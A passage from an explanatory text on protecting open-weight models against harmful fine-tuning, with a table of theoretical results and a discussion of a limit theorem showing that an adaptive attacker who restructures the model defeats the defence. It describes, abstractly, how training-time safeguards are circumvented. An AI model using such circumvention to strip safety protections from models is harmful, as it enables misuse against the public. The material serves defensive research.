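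| Convergence bounds | Any with a smooth loss (also convex for the second) | Any | Gradient descent or Nesterov's method | Trains the model as published |
| Limit theorem | Feed-forward networks under the stated assumptions | Any bounded data | Splitting matrices before training | Understands the defence and can restructure the model |
| Condition number | A linear extractor with a linear layer on top | One harmful and one permitted dataset, both known | Gradient descent with a fixed step size | Leaves the extractor and features alone |

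The limit theorem is the only result in the table that covers an attacker who understands the defence and reacts to it, and in that case the defence fails. Failure is easier to prove than protection because one working attack is enough, whereas a proof of protection has to rule out every attack, including changes to the model that nobody has thought of yet.

Rosati and colleagues suggest looking for security guarantees outside training, for example in hardware that checks what software is running or in encryption that allows only certain computations with a model. Such schemes might give firmer guarantees, but they would do so by removing some of the control over the weights that makes an open-weight model useful to the hospital.
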